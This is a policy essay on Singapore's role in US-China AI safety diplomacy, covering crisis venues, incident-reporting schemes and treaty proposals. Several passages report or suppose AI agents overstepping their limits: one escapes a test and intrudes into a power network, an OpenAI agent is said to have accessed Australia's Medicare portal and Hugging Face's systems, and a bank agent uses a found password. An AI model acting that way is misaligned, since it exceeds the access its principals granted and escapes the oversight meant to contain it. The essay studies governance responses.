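Singapore's best test of a standing venue is the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security forum that the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, runs every year in a Singapore hotel. Defence ministers give speeches, but much of the value is in their private meetings.

| Year | US and Chinese defence chiefs at the forum |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The two sides discussed keeping lines of communication open |
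| 2023 | Both attended but held no substantive talks |
| 2024 | They met, for the first substantive talks in person in 18 months |
| 2025 | China's minister, Dong Jun, did not attend |
| 2026 | Dong did not attend |

The 2023 forum fits the crisis argument least well. It came a few months after the balloon incident, when the US and Chinese militaries badly needed to talk. Both defence ministers were in the same hotel, but they held no proper meeting. Asialink's *All Talk, No Dialogue on Asian Security* reports that Austin said the right time for dialogue was "anytime and every time", but that China was in no hurry. The forum was more useful a year later, once both sides wanted to talk again.

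Dong's absence in 2026 followed no obvious breakdown in relations, since Trump had been in Beijing two weeks earlier. A great power can apparently skip Singapore when relations are good as well as bad. AFP (2026) reported that analysts took his absence as a sign of China's rising power. *'Where is China' ask delegates at Asian defence forum* (Aaj News, 2026) pointed out that he missed the chance to see the ministers of Australia, France, Britain, Japan and the United States.

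Chan Chun Sing, Singapore's current defence minister, argues that the forum is still valuable when a minister does not attend. In Mothership's *Chinese delegation made their presence felt, we respect their participation* (2026), he asks people to stop calling the Chinese delegation low-level. He says that when one of his closest counterparts could not come, they kept in touch by telephone to reduce the risk of miscalculation. This is good evidence that established personal ties can work without a meeting. But these are Singapore's ties, and they do not give Washington and Beijing the same kind of relationship with each other.

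### Agreed terms for an incident

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American servers, and someone in Washington calls to say it was an accident. To believe this, the Chinese side would want to know whether anyone told the agent to attack, whether it is still running and whether it has copied itself elsewhere. The call will go badly if the two sides mean different things by "autonomous" or "contained".

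Before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, it was still unclear how to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, thinks the two governments should agree on contact points, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. He told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that these would help establish facts and intentions early, and that the governments need not trust each other first, only accept that both are vulnerable.

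Navies already have a similar code, the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which gives crews standard signals and manoeuvres for when ships meet unexpectedly. Southeast Asian defence ministers adopted it, and their navies practised it with China's in 2018. In a speech published by Singapore's Ministry of Defence (2023), Ng said that coast guards and other paramilitary vessels should follow it too. An AI code would have a similar gap if it covered governments but not the companies that run the models.

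Terms can also hide a disagreement, and an agreement that relies on such terms means little. Kimmel points out that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protection against foreign technology, whereas an American official would mean protecting users.

To help with this, a host has to do far more than it would for a summit. It needs staff who understand the technology and can draft in Chinese and English, and it has to bring the same specialists back to revise the terms as systems change. Guest and colleagues suggest that experts write a glossary of AI safety terms together, partly because the work would get them used to cooperating. Singapore has made a start, since the ISE's drafters have twice agreed on descriptions of technical problems. The 2026 report also lists shared incident reporting as an area of mutual interest, but this is still some way from a severity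 scale that two governments would use in an emergency.

Of the three services, agreed terms depend least on goodwill during a crisis. China can refuse to take a call or send a minister, but its engineers would probably still know a definition they helped write. They might use it to brief their leaders even if nobody in Washington got through. This last step is also an inference, and no publicly known AI incident has tested it.

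### Why a summit is different from a technical channel

Singapore's success in hosting summits in 2015 and 2018 is weak evidence of how well it would serve as a channel for AI incidents. Leaders arrange a summit over weeks and have the authority to make decisions there. An incident channel has to work within hours, among people several ranks lower who must first find out what happened. They need a secure line and a common vocabulary, and their location hardly matters. They would not fly to Singapore while an AI agent was still loose on a network, though they might meet there afterwards to compare accounts or repair relations.

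Even a successful summit can have little lasting effect. The document Trump and Kim signed contained weaker versions of pledges North Korea had made in 1994 and 2005, according to the Singapore Institute of International Affairs (SIIA), a think tank. Balakrishnan had said beforehand that both leaders accepted that a single meeting could not settle 70 years of suspicion. He called the summit an occasion to start building a "reservoir of trust", though he did not rule out a bigger surprise from two unconventional leaders.

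### What the argument depends on

A calculation with invented numbers helps show where supporters and sceptics disagree. A venue's crisis value is the chance of a serious incident, multiplied by the chance that the two sides use the venue when one happens, multiplied by the benefit if they do. Suppose that over some period the chance of an incident is 0.3, the benefit is 100, and the venue's routine work, such as agreeing on research priorities, is worth 2.

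| | Chance of an incident | Chance of use | Benefit | Crisis value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 0.3 | 0.2 | 100 | 6 |
| Sceptic | 0.3 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.6 |

The supporter and the sceptic agree about how likely an incident is and how much good the venue could do, but disagree about how likely anyone is to use it. Because of that difference alone, the supporter estimates that the venue is worth three times as much in a crisis as in ordinary times, while the sceptic estimates that it is worth less than a third as much. With these numbers, the venue is worth more in a crisis if the chance of use is above about 0.067, or one incident in 15.

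"Use" has to include more than meetings in Singapore. It also counts if two people who met at the ISE phone each other, or if a ministry borrows a definition from the ISE's report. But the benefit should include only what Singapore adds over other venues. If Geneva could do nine-tenths as well, the benefit falls from 100 to 10, and even the supporter's figure drops to 0.6.

Some sceptics would expect a smaller benefit for another reason. Oriana Skylar Mastro of Stanford University told Reuters that China decides whether to escalate based on whether it wants a war. "You're not going to get a war on accident," she said. If she is right, better communication prevents fewer disasters than Ng supposes. But an AI incident could still do great damage without starting a war, and a quick exchange of facts might help limit it.

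Nobody has a good estimate of how likely governments are to use a neutral venue in a crisis, and people's guesses may depend on their work. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial AI talks to rate the chance that a government dialogue would make progress on each of twelve topics. The participants in the unofficial talks were more hopeful on nearly all of them. The groups were tiny and came largely from his own contacts, and he did not ask about venues. Still, the former officials had sat through more of the failures. Governments also probably become less likely to use a venue as a crisis gets worse, because that is when they cut contact to make a point, so a venue's record in mild disputes will tend to overstate its chance of being used in a severe one.

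## The case that small-state venues are marginal

Hardly anyone seems to have criticised the Singapore Consensus directly in print. Sceptics have instead written about AI summits, US-China talks and the influence of "middle powers", countries that don't build the most advanced AI but still have some weight abroad. Their arguments could support the conclusion that Singapore is marginal in its total effect, because AI would develop in much the same way without it, or that it is marginal for its cost, because the same money and effort would do more good elsewhere. Most of the sceptics argue only that the effect is tiny, and a cheap meeting with a tiny effect can still be worth holding.

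### Washington and Beijing can talk directly

The most capable AI models come from two countries whose leaders can meet when they want to. Biden and Xi reached their 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons directly, and so did Trump and Xi when they agreed to open a dialogue on AI. Anton Leicht, in *What AI Summits Are For*, predicts that America and China will govern the technology "unaffected by the rest of the world". Even people who run unofficial talks accept much of this. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who convenes Track 2 meetings between American and Chinese AI experts, argues that the two powers will have to build the foundation for everyone else (Singer, 2026).

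The sceptic can also explain why the two governments sometimes don't talk. At least one of them doesn't want to, and an invitation from a third country may not change that, as it didn't at the Shangri-La Dialogue in 2023.

Capri (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, he argues that because the US and China won't cooperate on safety, it falls to middle powers to build international frameworks. But he wrote three months before Trump and Xi agreed to talk, and he accepts that the two countries' actions will still affect the risks more than anyone else's.

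A better reply is that the direct talks have been short of people who understand the technology. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent technical experts to the 2024 talks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about American controls on chip exports. The September 2026 arrangement may be no more technical. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, describes it as an open line between US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, with no standing body of specialists. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, urge both countries to send technical experts along with their senior officials.

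Unofficial talks can supply some of that expertise. According to Brookings, the American and Chinese teams in the Brookings-Tsinghua series worked discreetly, partly to help their governments gain confidence in dealing with each other. Biden and Xi then endorsed an official dialogue in November 2023. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a report from Founders Pledge, a charity that has funded several such dialogues, credits the series with helping both sides agree on what words like "autonomy" mean.

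So official talks do not make expert exchange redundant. This supports unofficial talks in general more than it supports Singapore, because Brookings and Tsinghua did not need the ISE, and the Track 2 experts who met around the time of the 2024 official talks met in Thailand. Singapore would have a stronger claim if governments had turned to it, or to people who met there, when AI incidents occurred in 2026.

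### The people who attend already agree

People who fly to Singapore to discuss AI safety research probably already think it is important. In Kimmel's small poll for ChinaTalk, participants in unofficial talks considered the topics more urgent and more promising than former officials did. The former officials gave only two of the twelve topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. A meeting made up mostly of people from unofficial talks could easily overestimate what governments will accept.

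The people who decide how fast AI develops mostly don't attend Singapore's meetings, and the researchers who do may have little influence over them. Leicht makes a similar complaint in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, suspecting that most of the powerful people in AI have never heard of a campaign at the UN for "red lines", or limits that AI developers must never cross.

Inviting more powerful people would not necessarily help. India's AI summit in February 2026 drew heads of state and chief executives. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that it was also criticised for corporate capture and for physically shutting out civil society groups. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) calls the summit too crowded to make real progress on international rules. It describes small expert meetings as more promising. These meetings,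 with support from "consensus-building states, like Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland", can test ideas before larger gatherings take them up.

Participants can also take what they learn to people with more authority. Founders Pledge interviewed organisers of unofficial talks and found that both sides usually expect participants to brief their governments afterwards. Its report cites Matthew Evangelista's history of the Pugwash meetings during the Cold War. The Soviet government kept military data so secret that Soviet moderates, who already favoured restraint, relied on foreign contacts for basic facts about the balance of forces. That information later helped them win policy arguments under Gorbachev.

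The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists, are a more recent example. At the 2024 meeting, the scientists drafted a statement and presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state. Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements in forming policy. His remark appears in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an announcement from FAR.AI, the dialogues' umbrella organisation, so it is hardly independent evidence. His claim also concerns meetings that deliberately included senior political figures.

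A meeting of people who already agree can therefore still be useful. But mistrust between the United States and China can keep its message from getting through, and RAND, an American research organisation, found that this mistrust was already stifling the impact of Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks. Singapore's meetings can be useful in this way only if the people who still come from the two countries can reach someone with authority, and that person acts on what they hear.

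### A list of priorities cannot restrain a race

When Washington proposed an alert system for AI incidents in September 2026, Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies told Lim and Kok that "little will change" in the competition between the two countries, because companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage. He was speaking of the alert system, not Singapore's meetings, and he thought the system could still build some confidence. But a list of research topics gives companies even less reason to stop than an alert system does.

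Chatham House thinks the non-binding principles agreed so far "shrink in the face of accelerating technology". Requiring consensus can weaken a text further. A draft of the final statement leaked before the 2025 Paris summit, and *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls the draft vague and empty of firm commitments. The Times reported that the US had insisted the statement not mention existential risk, environmental effects or the United Nations.

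A simple game shows why wording alone may do so little. Capri describes military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China would be safer if both held back, but each speeds up for fear of falling behind. The numbers below are invented. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| | China holds back | China races |
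|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 point by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for China, so racing is better for each country whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, when they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. A research agenda doesn't change these payoffs, but inspections with a penalty would. If a country that raced lost 2 points, holding back would become the better choice whatever the other side did.

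The outcome also changes if winning alone is worth less than the players think. Suppose a country that races alone gets 2 instead of 4, because a rushed system might harm the country that built it. Each side then prefers to hold back as long as it is confident that the other will, so learning what the other side believes is valuable even without a treaty. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, relies on something like this when he says that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get rivals to talk. Greminger runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which convenes such talks.

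However, the beliefs that matter most in this game are those of political leaders and company executives. The German Marshall Fund reports that Trump wrote in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That sounds much more like the table above than the gentler version, and two reports by scientists have not visibly changed his mind.

Some American conservatives would reply that it is just as well the Consensus imposes no duties. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, cites two earlier treaties as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage, but Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and began building without limits, while the other navies had spent years planning around the rules. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building a huge weapons programme. R Street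 argues that cheating on an AI treaty would be even easier, because inspectors can measure a battleship but cannot tell what a model can do by counting its parameters.

This makes a case for talking without signing anything, but it does not show that talking restrains anyone. A better answer is that the Consensus aims to guide research, including research on verification. If cheating is the main obstacle to an agreement, better ways to detect it have to come first. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet specialists worked together on checking nuclear tests and helped later arms control agreements. The sceptic is right that the Consensus cannot slow the race, but it could help make a later agreement possible if somebody funds and does the verification work.

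### Meetings can take the place of action

A government may want to be seen discussing AI safety without doing much about it. Kimmel lists several reasons Washington and Beijing might like to "talk but do nothing". They may need something positive to announce at a summit otherwise full of disputes, want to look responsible, or hope to delay binding rules. A company has similar reasons to send a researcher to Singapore and mention it in its next safety report.

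Hosts can mistake attention for influence too. Biden signed a detailed executive order on AI only days before Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley. A commentary published shortly after the summit by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described this as a sign that Washington did not regard Britain as a relevant partner. Greminger favours more international cooperation but concedes that efforts so far have been "mostly disjointed and reactive".

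A meeting can replace action, though, only if someone was ready to act without it. Singapore could not have slowed OpenAI or Alibaba by cancelling the ISE. Hosting it has not stopped the Singapore AI Safety Institute from testing models with other countries. Biden's order, whatever it meant for Britain's standing, shows that a summit and domestic action can come in the same week.

The danger is greater in Washington and Beijing, where officials do have the power to act. But the Consensus warns that research is no substitute for policy, and critics could quote that warning to any official who cited the document as a reason not to regulate. This reply mostly works for governments. It is less convincing for companies, which can claim credit for sending people to a safety meeting whether or not they change their plans.

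### The hawkish case against exchange

Some American critics worry more that exchange with China is harmful than that it is useless. Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, make the broadest case in *Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024). They begin with Westinghouse, an American company whose reactor design became the core of China's nuclear energy programme under a 2006 agreement. They write that entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical and design data from the company over the next decade, and that by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. They add that Beijing has broken promises on climate and North Korean sanctions, and conclude that cooperation "should be earned, not assumed". On AI, they expect Beijing to offer cooperation on safety in return for access to American technology.

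McGuire argues more narrowly that Beijing mainly sees safety talks as a way to catch up, and that it would not keep an agreement that limited its own AI. He accepts that the United States and China both want to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, and that talks could build relationships useful later. He estimated that China was eight months behind and that tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He would tighten the controls while holding talks limited to safety, so that Beijing would eventually have a reason to bargain seriously.

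Participants at a meeting like the ISE might spread technical knowledge, and they might also unintentionally disclose what their country's systems can already do, which IAPS lists as a separate risk. American suspicion has grown since the second exchange. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious campaigns to copy American models by training on their output, and Beijing called the charge groundless. One of the six was Alibaba, whose staff contributed to the 2026 Consensus.

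Such leaks are more likely in corridor conversations or any later joint testing than in the published reports. Participants can reduce the risk by sticking to safer topics, but organisers can't eliminate it.

The Westinghouse case is also a poor match, because the company was helping to build reactors and had detailed designs to steal. A closer precedent might be Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which opened in 1998. Bucknall and colleagues write that such American ventures gave China's technology industry a significant boost. But in 2015 a team there also introduced deep residual networks, a way of building much deeper neural networks that greatly advanced AI for everyone. Knowledge went in both directions, though that may not reassure a government that cares mainly about its lead.

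Former American officials have argued for contact on security grounds. Jeannette Chu, who dealt with export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, said talks let Washington see where Chinese AI is going and what its weaknesses are (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Founders Pledge agrees that intelligence gathering is normal at unofficial talks. Even the seating can show whether a country's officials take its safety scientists seriously. But if Washington values the ISE as a place to find weaknesses, Chinese security officials have a good reason to keep their experts at home.

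The charge that Singapore could slow the leading side is weaker. The Consensus binds nobody, and no one at the ISE can trade away export controls. Critics also cannot easily argue both that the Consensus is too weak to restrain a race and that it will hold America back. R Street comes closest to reconciling the two claims by warning that harmless talks can gradually lead to binding limits. It still favours dialogue and voluntary norms, and a technical exchange that produces no treaty largely fits that description.

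### Small effects and small costs

The ISE may be good value even if it has almost no effect on the race. Founders Pledge made or advised on grants of about $100,000 each for a US-China dialogue run by Carnegie China and for the Brookings AI dialogue. The ISE is larger. In 2026, more than 100 people spent two days there, which adds up to over 200 working days, or nearly a year of one person's work, not counting travel and drafting.

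Suppose, using invented figures, that an exchange costs $2 million in money and time and might help prevent an accident that would do $1 billion of damage. The exchange pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the accident by 0.2 percentage points. A reduction of 1 point has an expected benefit of $10 million, five times the cost. If the reduction is only 0.1 points, the expected benefit is $1 million, and the money is better spent elsewhere. Most observers would call either effect marginal, and nobody could measure the difference between them by watching the AI race.

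Low cost alone is not enough. Founders Pledge points out that a more expensive dialogue can be better value if comfortable hotels and good flights attract senior people and the organisers can afford to bring them back. Singapore also gets benefits besides safety, such as standing with both powers and contact with companies it would like to attract, so the government could reasonably judge the meeting worthwhile even if an outside donor would not.

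Leicht argues that the AI safety movement has few capable people, little money and limited credibility, and that it wastes all three when it tries to influence American and Chinese developers from abroad. He wants advocates in middle powers to help their own governments prepare for AI-enabled crime, lost jobs and economic dependence on foreign AI companies. The ISE's new work on societal resilience already does some of this.

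He also thinks such efforts have made AI safety less popular in the United States, where opponents can present it as foreign interference. But he is writing about laws that reach abroad, such as the EU's AI Act, and about treaties and plans to pressure Washington. American companies go to Singapore by choice, and nobody there can give them orders. His warning applies more strongly to a country that starts proposing international rules.

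## The case for moving from hosting talks to proposing rules

In the autumn of 2026 Singapore began not only hosting talks about AI but also proposing rules for it. A year earlier its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, had told the UN General Assembly that AI "requires guardrails", according to a UN summary. In September 2026 he raised the idea of a treaty. Within the same six-week period, Singapore endorsed a declaration on controlling the most advanced models, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents.

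The argument for proposing rules starts with how little influence a host has. Lee Hsien Loong said in 2018 that Singapore only poured the tea and coffee. That role is tolerable when two other countries are settling their own dispute, but AI can harm Singapore too. Its banks, hospitals and ministries use models built by companies elsewhere, and Wong pointed out, as AsiaOne reported, that what anyone knows about the safety of these models comes mainly from their developers. Balakrishnan told the UN that any lasting arrangement must give all states a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models or much money, according to Garekar.

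Small states also have some experience of making rules. Rena Lee, a Singaporean ambassador, presided over the negotiations for the High Seas Treaty, and Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's representative at the UN, chaired a cyber-security group that reached consensus among the major powers. Balakrishnan cited both in Asia News Network's *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore*. Singapore also convenes the Forum of Small States, whose members, about 108 according to digital minister Josephine Teo in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo* (2026), make up more than half of the UN. But Lee and Gafoor chaired negotiations that governments had already agreed to hold. Persuading governments to start negotiations is harder, especially when Washington opposes global rules on AI.

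### What a framework convention would do

Balakrishnan asked governments to explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Turkey's president made a similar call at the same session. A framework convention is a treaty that sets principles and creates institutions, leaving detailed duties to later agreements. The best-known example is the UN climate convention.

In the 1992 climate convention, governments agreed to keep greenhouse gases from reaching a dangerous level, but did not specify the level or give any country a binding target for cutting emissions. They set up a regular conference of members, a secretariat and two advisory bodies, and promised to report their emissions. The harder bargaining came later, when the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets for industrialised countries and the Paris Agreement of 2015 had every country set its own.

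An AI convention could work the same way. The first text might commit governments to keeping AI under human control, define a serious incident and require each member to name an office that others can contact. A later protocol could say which model capabilities should trigger extra safeguards. Governments could join before settling the hardest questions and would have a permanent place to keep negotiating.

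The climate example also shows how slow this can be. Kyoto's targets did not take legal effect until 2005, 13 years after governments adopted the convention. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and in January 2026 Trump ordered a withdrawal from the convention itself. Governments moved faster on the ozone layer. They adopted a framework convention in 1985 and, two years later, the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that were damaging it. But few companies made those chemicals, substitutes were feasible, and the US government pushed for the deal. An AI convention would not have US support at present.

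Balakrishnan also suggested an international institution and gave two examples with very different powers. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) agrees technical standards and coordinates the use of radio frequencies, but does not inspect laboratories. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. According to Zaidi (2026), in *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*, Wong leaned towards the stronger model on 12 October, when he called for an independent watchdog that could audit AI systems and tighten its requirements over time.

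The IAEA is an awkward precedent, though. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept them only voluntarily. An AI agency on the same terms would have the least authority over the two countries that build the most capable models.

Neither man asked for a halt to AI development. Balakrishnan said it was too late for one, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake, and compared safeguards to the brakes that let someone drive a fast car safely. Not asking for a halt makes the proposal easier for AI companies to accept, but it also means the treaty would have to keep up with a technology that nobody is slowing down.

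### The declaration led by Finland and Norway

Five days before that speech, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier models are the most capable ones available. The signatories want:

- companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks;
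- governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations;
- UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, including Wong and the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Anthony Albanese also signed as leader of Australia, where an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to the government's Medicare statistics portal. The United States and China were not on the list, nor were Britain, France, Japan and India.

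Garekar describes the signatories as seeking binding international oversight, but the text is weaker than that and does not contain the word "binding". The testing is supposed to be mandatory, but the companies themselves would write the protocols, and the governments promised only to explore an institution, so a leader could sign without changing any laws.

The signatories have at least kept meeting. On 28 October, Finland and Norway held a virtual leaders' meeting with 22 countries and the European Commission. *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026) reports that Norway will make frontier AI safety its main theme when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. Norway also signed an agreement with Britain that covers AI security and international governance, the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial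 Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). This is more follow-up than most declarations get, although much of it comes from Norway.

### How airlines learn from near misses

Wong proposed the incident-reporting pilot at the October meeting and modelled it on aviation. Teo had made the comparison six weeks earlier, when she said AI may eventually need layers of safeguards and standards like those in civil aviation, which give people the confidence to use the technology (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

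A 1974 accident shows why airlines report near misses. A TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA's staff remove identifying details, look for patterns, alert whoever can fix the problem and publish what others should know. The FAA does not use the reports against the people who file them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. It also usually waives the penalty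 for an unintended violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

Accidents go through a separate process. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can send representatives. The investigators try to prevent another crash and do not assign blame. A similar process for AI might let American specialists join an Australian inquiry into an American company's agent.

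| | NASA's scheme for near misses | Wong's proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics | Governments, businesses and other users of AI |
| What is protected | The reporter's identity, and usually the reporter from penalties | Legitimate security and commercial secrets; no promise yet on penalties |
| Who learns | Airlines, manufacturers, regulators and the public | Participating countries at first |

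Wong wants to hear from users because they see failures that developers miss or have no duty to disclose. For example, a bank's AI agent might find a stored password while reconciling accounts and use it to open a system it was never meant to enter. Suppose an employee notices and shuts the agent down before it does any harm. The bank might tell the model's developer, or nobody. Under a reporting scheme, it would describe which model it used, what access the agent had and how the employee caught it. If a hospital in Canada had reported something similar, the people reading both reports could warn everyone else who uses that model.

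### What the pilot would need

According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), participation in the pilot would be voluntary. Countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what details to record, then look for a secure way to exchange reports. They would consider a wider scheme only after trying this out. Wong also suggested that small groups of interested countries from different regions take the lead on particular tasks and build on existing work.

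The categories are probably the easiest part. Bucknall and colleagues rated common protocols the safest field, and the Singapore Consensus already favours shared incident reporting. The pilot would also need several things that Wong has left open.

One is an organisation trusted to receive the reports. The FAA's experience suggests that it should not be a regulator. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, which tests models at a university, might suit the role better than IMDA, which makes policy and promotes the industry. Another is a reason for companies to report. A pilot who reports gets protection from a penalty, but a bank has no licence for operating AI agents, so an international scheme would have no licence to protect. The bank mostly fears lawsuits, embarrassment and angry customers. Governments could promise not to use a report against the company that filed it, though some would have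 to change their laws to do so.

The scheme would also need help from developers. A bank can describe what its agent did, but often only the developer can work out why, because it holds the model and many of the records. AI reports can also be dangerous in a way that aviation reports usually aren't, because a detailed account of how an agent got around its restrictions may help someone who wants another agent to do the same. Software security researchers handle a similar problem by telling the manufacturer first and the public once the flaw is fixed, and an AI scheme could copy this approach.

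No country had publicly joined the pilot when the meeting ended. Finland and Norway announced that experts from interested countries would keep working on AI safety, but they gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. The 22 countries at the meeting are therefore possible members at most.

### Whether a coalition can bind companies elsewhere

A treaty binds only the governments that join it, so a convention without the United States and China could not send inspectors to data centres in either country. Statements by Singapore's own ministers strengthen this objection. Wong said that the rules for frontier development have to be international, perhaps under the UN (Devaraj, 2026, *S'pore to ensure gains from AI rollout are shared widely*). Balakrishnan wants rules that, like traffic lights, mean the same thing in New York, Beijing, Moscow and Singapore, and a coalition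 of about 20 countries falls far short of that.

But governments can also regulate foreign companies that sell in their markets. A company that sells in Germany has to obey German and EU law there, wherever it is based. If making one version of its product is cheaper than making two, it may follow the stricter rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, because it has happened with EU rules on chemicals and privacy. The effect is strongest when the market is too large to abandon and the company cannot easily split its product.

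AI fits this pattern only in part. Companies can keep a model out of one region, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a version of its Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Safety testing is harder to limit to one region, because once a company has tested a model for biological risks to sell it in Europe, it has the results for every other market. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess their risks and report serious incidents. Most leading American developers signed the EU's code of practice on these duties in 2025, but Meta refused, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

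Singapore, with six million people, could not do this alone, so the coalition's market power depends heavily on Europe. Smaller members would add expertise, test results and votes at the UN. They could also write the same standard into their own rules, which would save companies the cost of meeting 20 different ones. ASEAN is attempting something like this for digital trade. *S’pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI* (Devaraj, 2026) reports that Wong called ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement a first step towards harmonising fragmented rules, and said Singapore would consider prioritising such initiatives when it chairs ASEAN in 2027.

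The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), signed in Paris on 9 November, is the best evidence so far that companies will join a coalition even when Washington does not. The signatories were nine governments, including Britain, France, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to work on common evaluations and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They did not promise to classify incidents in the same way, and only recognised the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements to that end. One of the companies was Hugging Face, an American host of AI models whose systems an OpenAI agent had broken into earlier in the year.

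Developers also promised to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This matters because market rules usually start to apply when a company offers a product for sale, and an agent can escape from a test months before that. But the Paris text sets no penalty for breaking the promise. Companies must comply with standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, a requirement that has little effect in a country whose authorities have done neither. Google, Meta and all the Chinese developers were absent.

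Open-weight models leave another gap, because regulators cannot use market rules to recall models that people have already downloaded. If Chinese developers stay outside the rules and keep publishing their weights, users in member countries could still run models that nobody tested to the agreed standard.

Writers on middle powers disagree about whether the effort is worthwhile. Capri wants these countries to build the frameworks, while Leicht wants them to prepare their own societies and fears a backlash against foreign rules aimed at American developers. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, said regulations exist only on paper without dedicated agencies to enforce them, according to a summary in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. He wants ASEAN to build institutions that can sustain AI governance across the region.

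The incident pilot is a better response to Leicht's warning than the convention is. The pilot imposes nothing on American companies, and Singapore and its partners would learn something about the systems they use even if no developer changed its behaviour. The proposed watchdog is much closer to what he warns against.

### Whether a host can also be an advocate

A host that campaigns for a treaty gives the treaty's opponents a reason to distrust its invitations. An American official who thinks global AI rules are a mistake might now wonder whether a research meeting in Singapore is a step towards such rules. R Street's warning that harmless talks can lead to binding limits becomes more plausible when the organiser is calling for a convention.

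Singaporean ministers answer that they are looking for common ground and do not want everyone to adopt the same laws. Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state for digital development, said this on 24 September at a forum in Singapore on business with China, three days after Wong signed the Nordic appeal. He wanted countries to agree on how to evaluate models, when to apply extra safeguards and how to report incidents, and asked for channels "that remain open, even when competition is intense" (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

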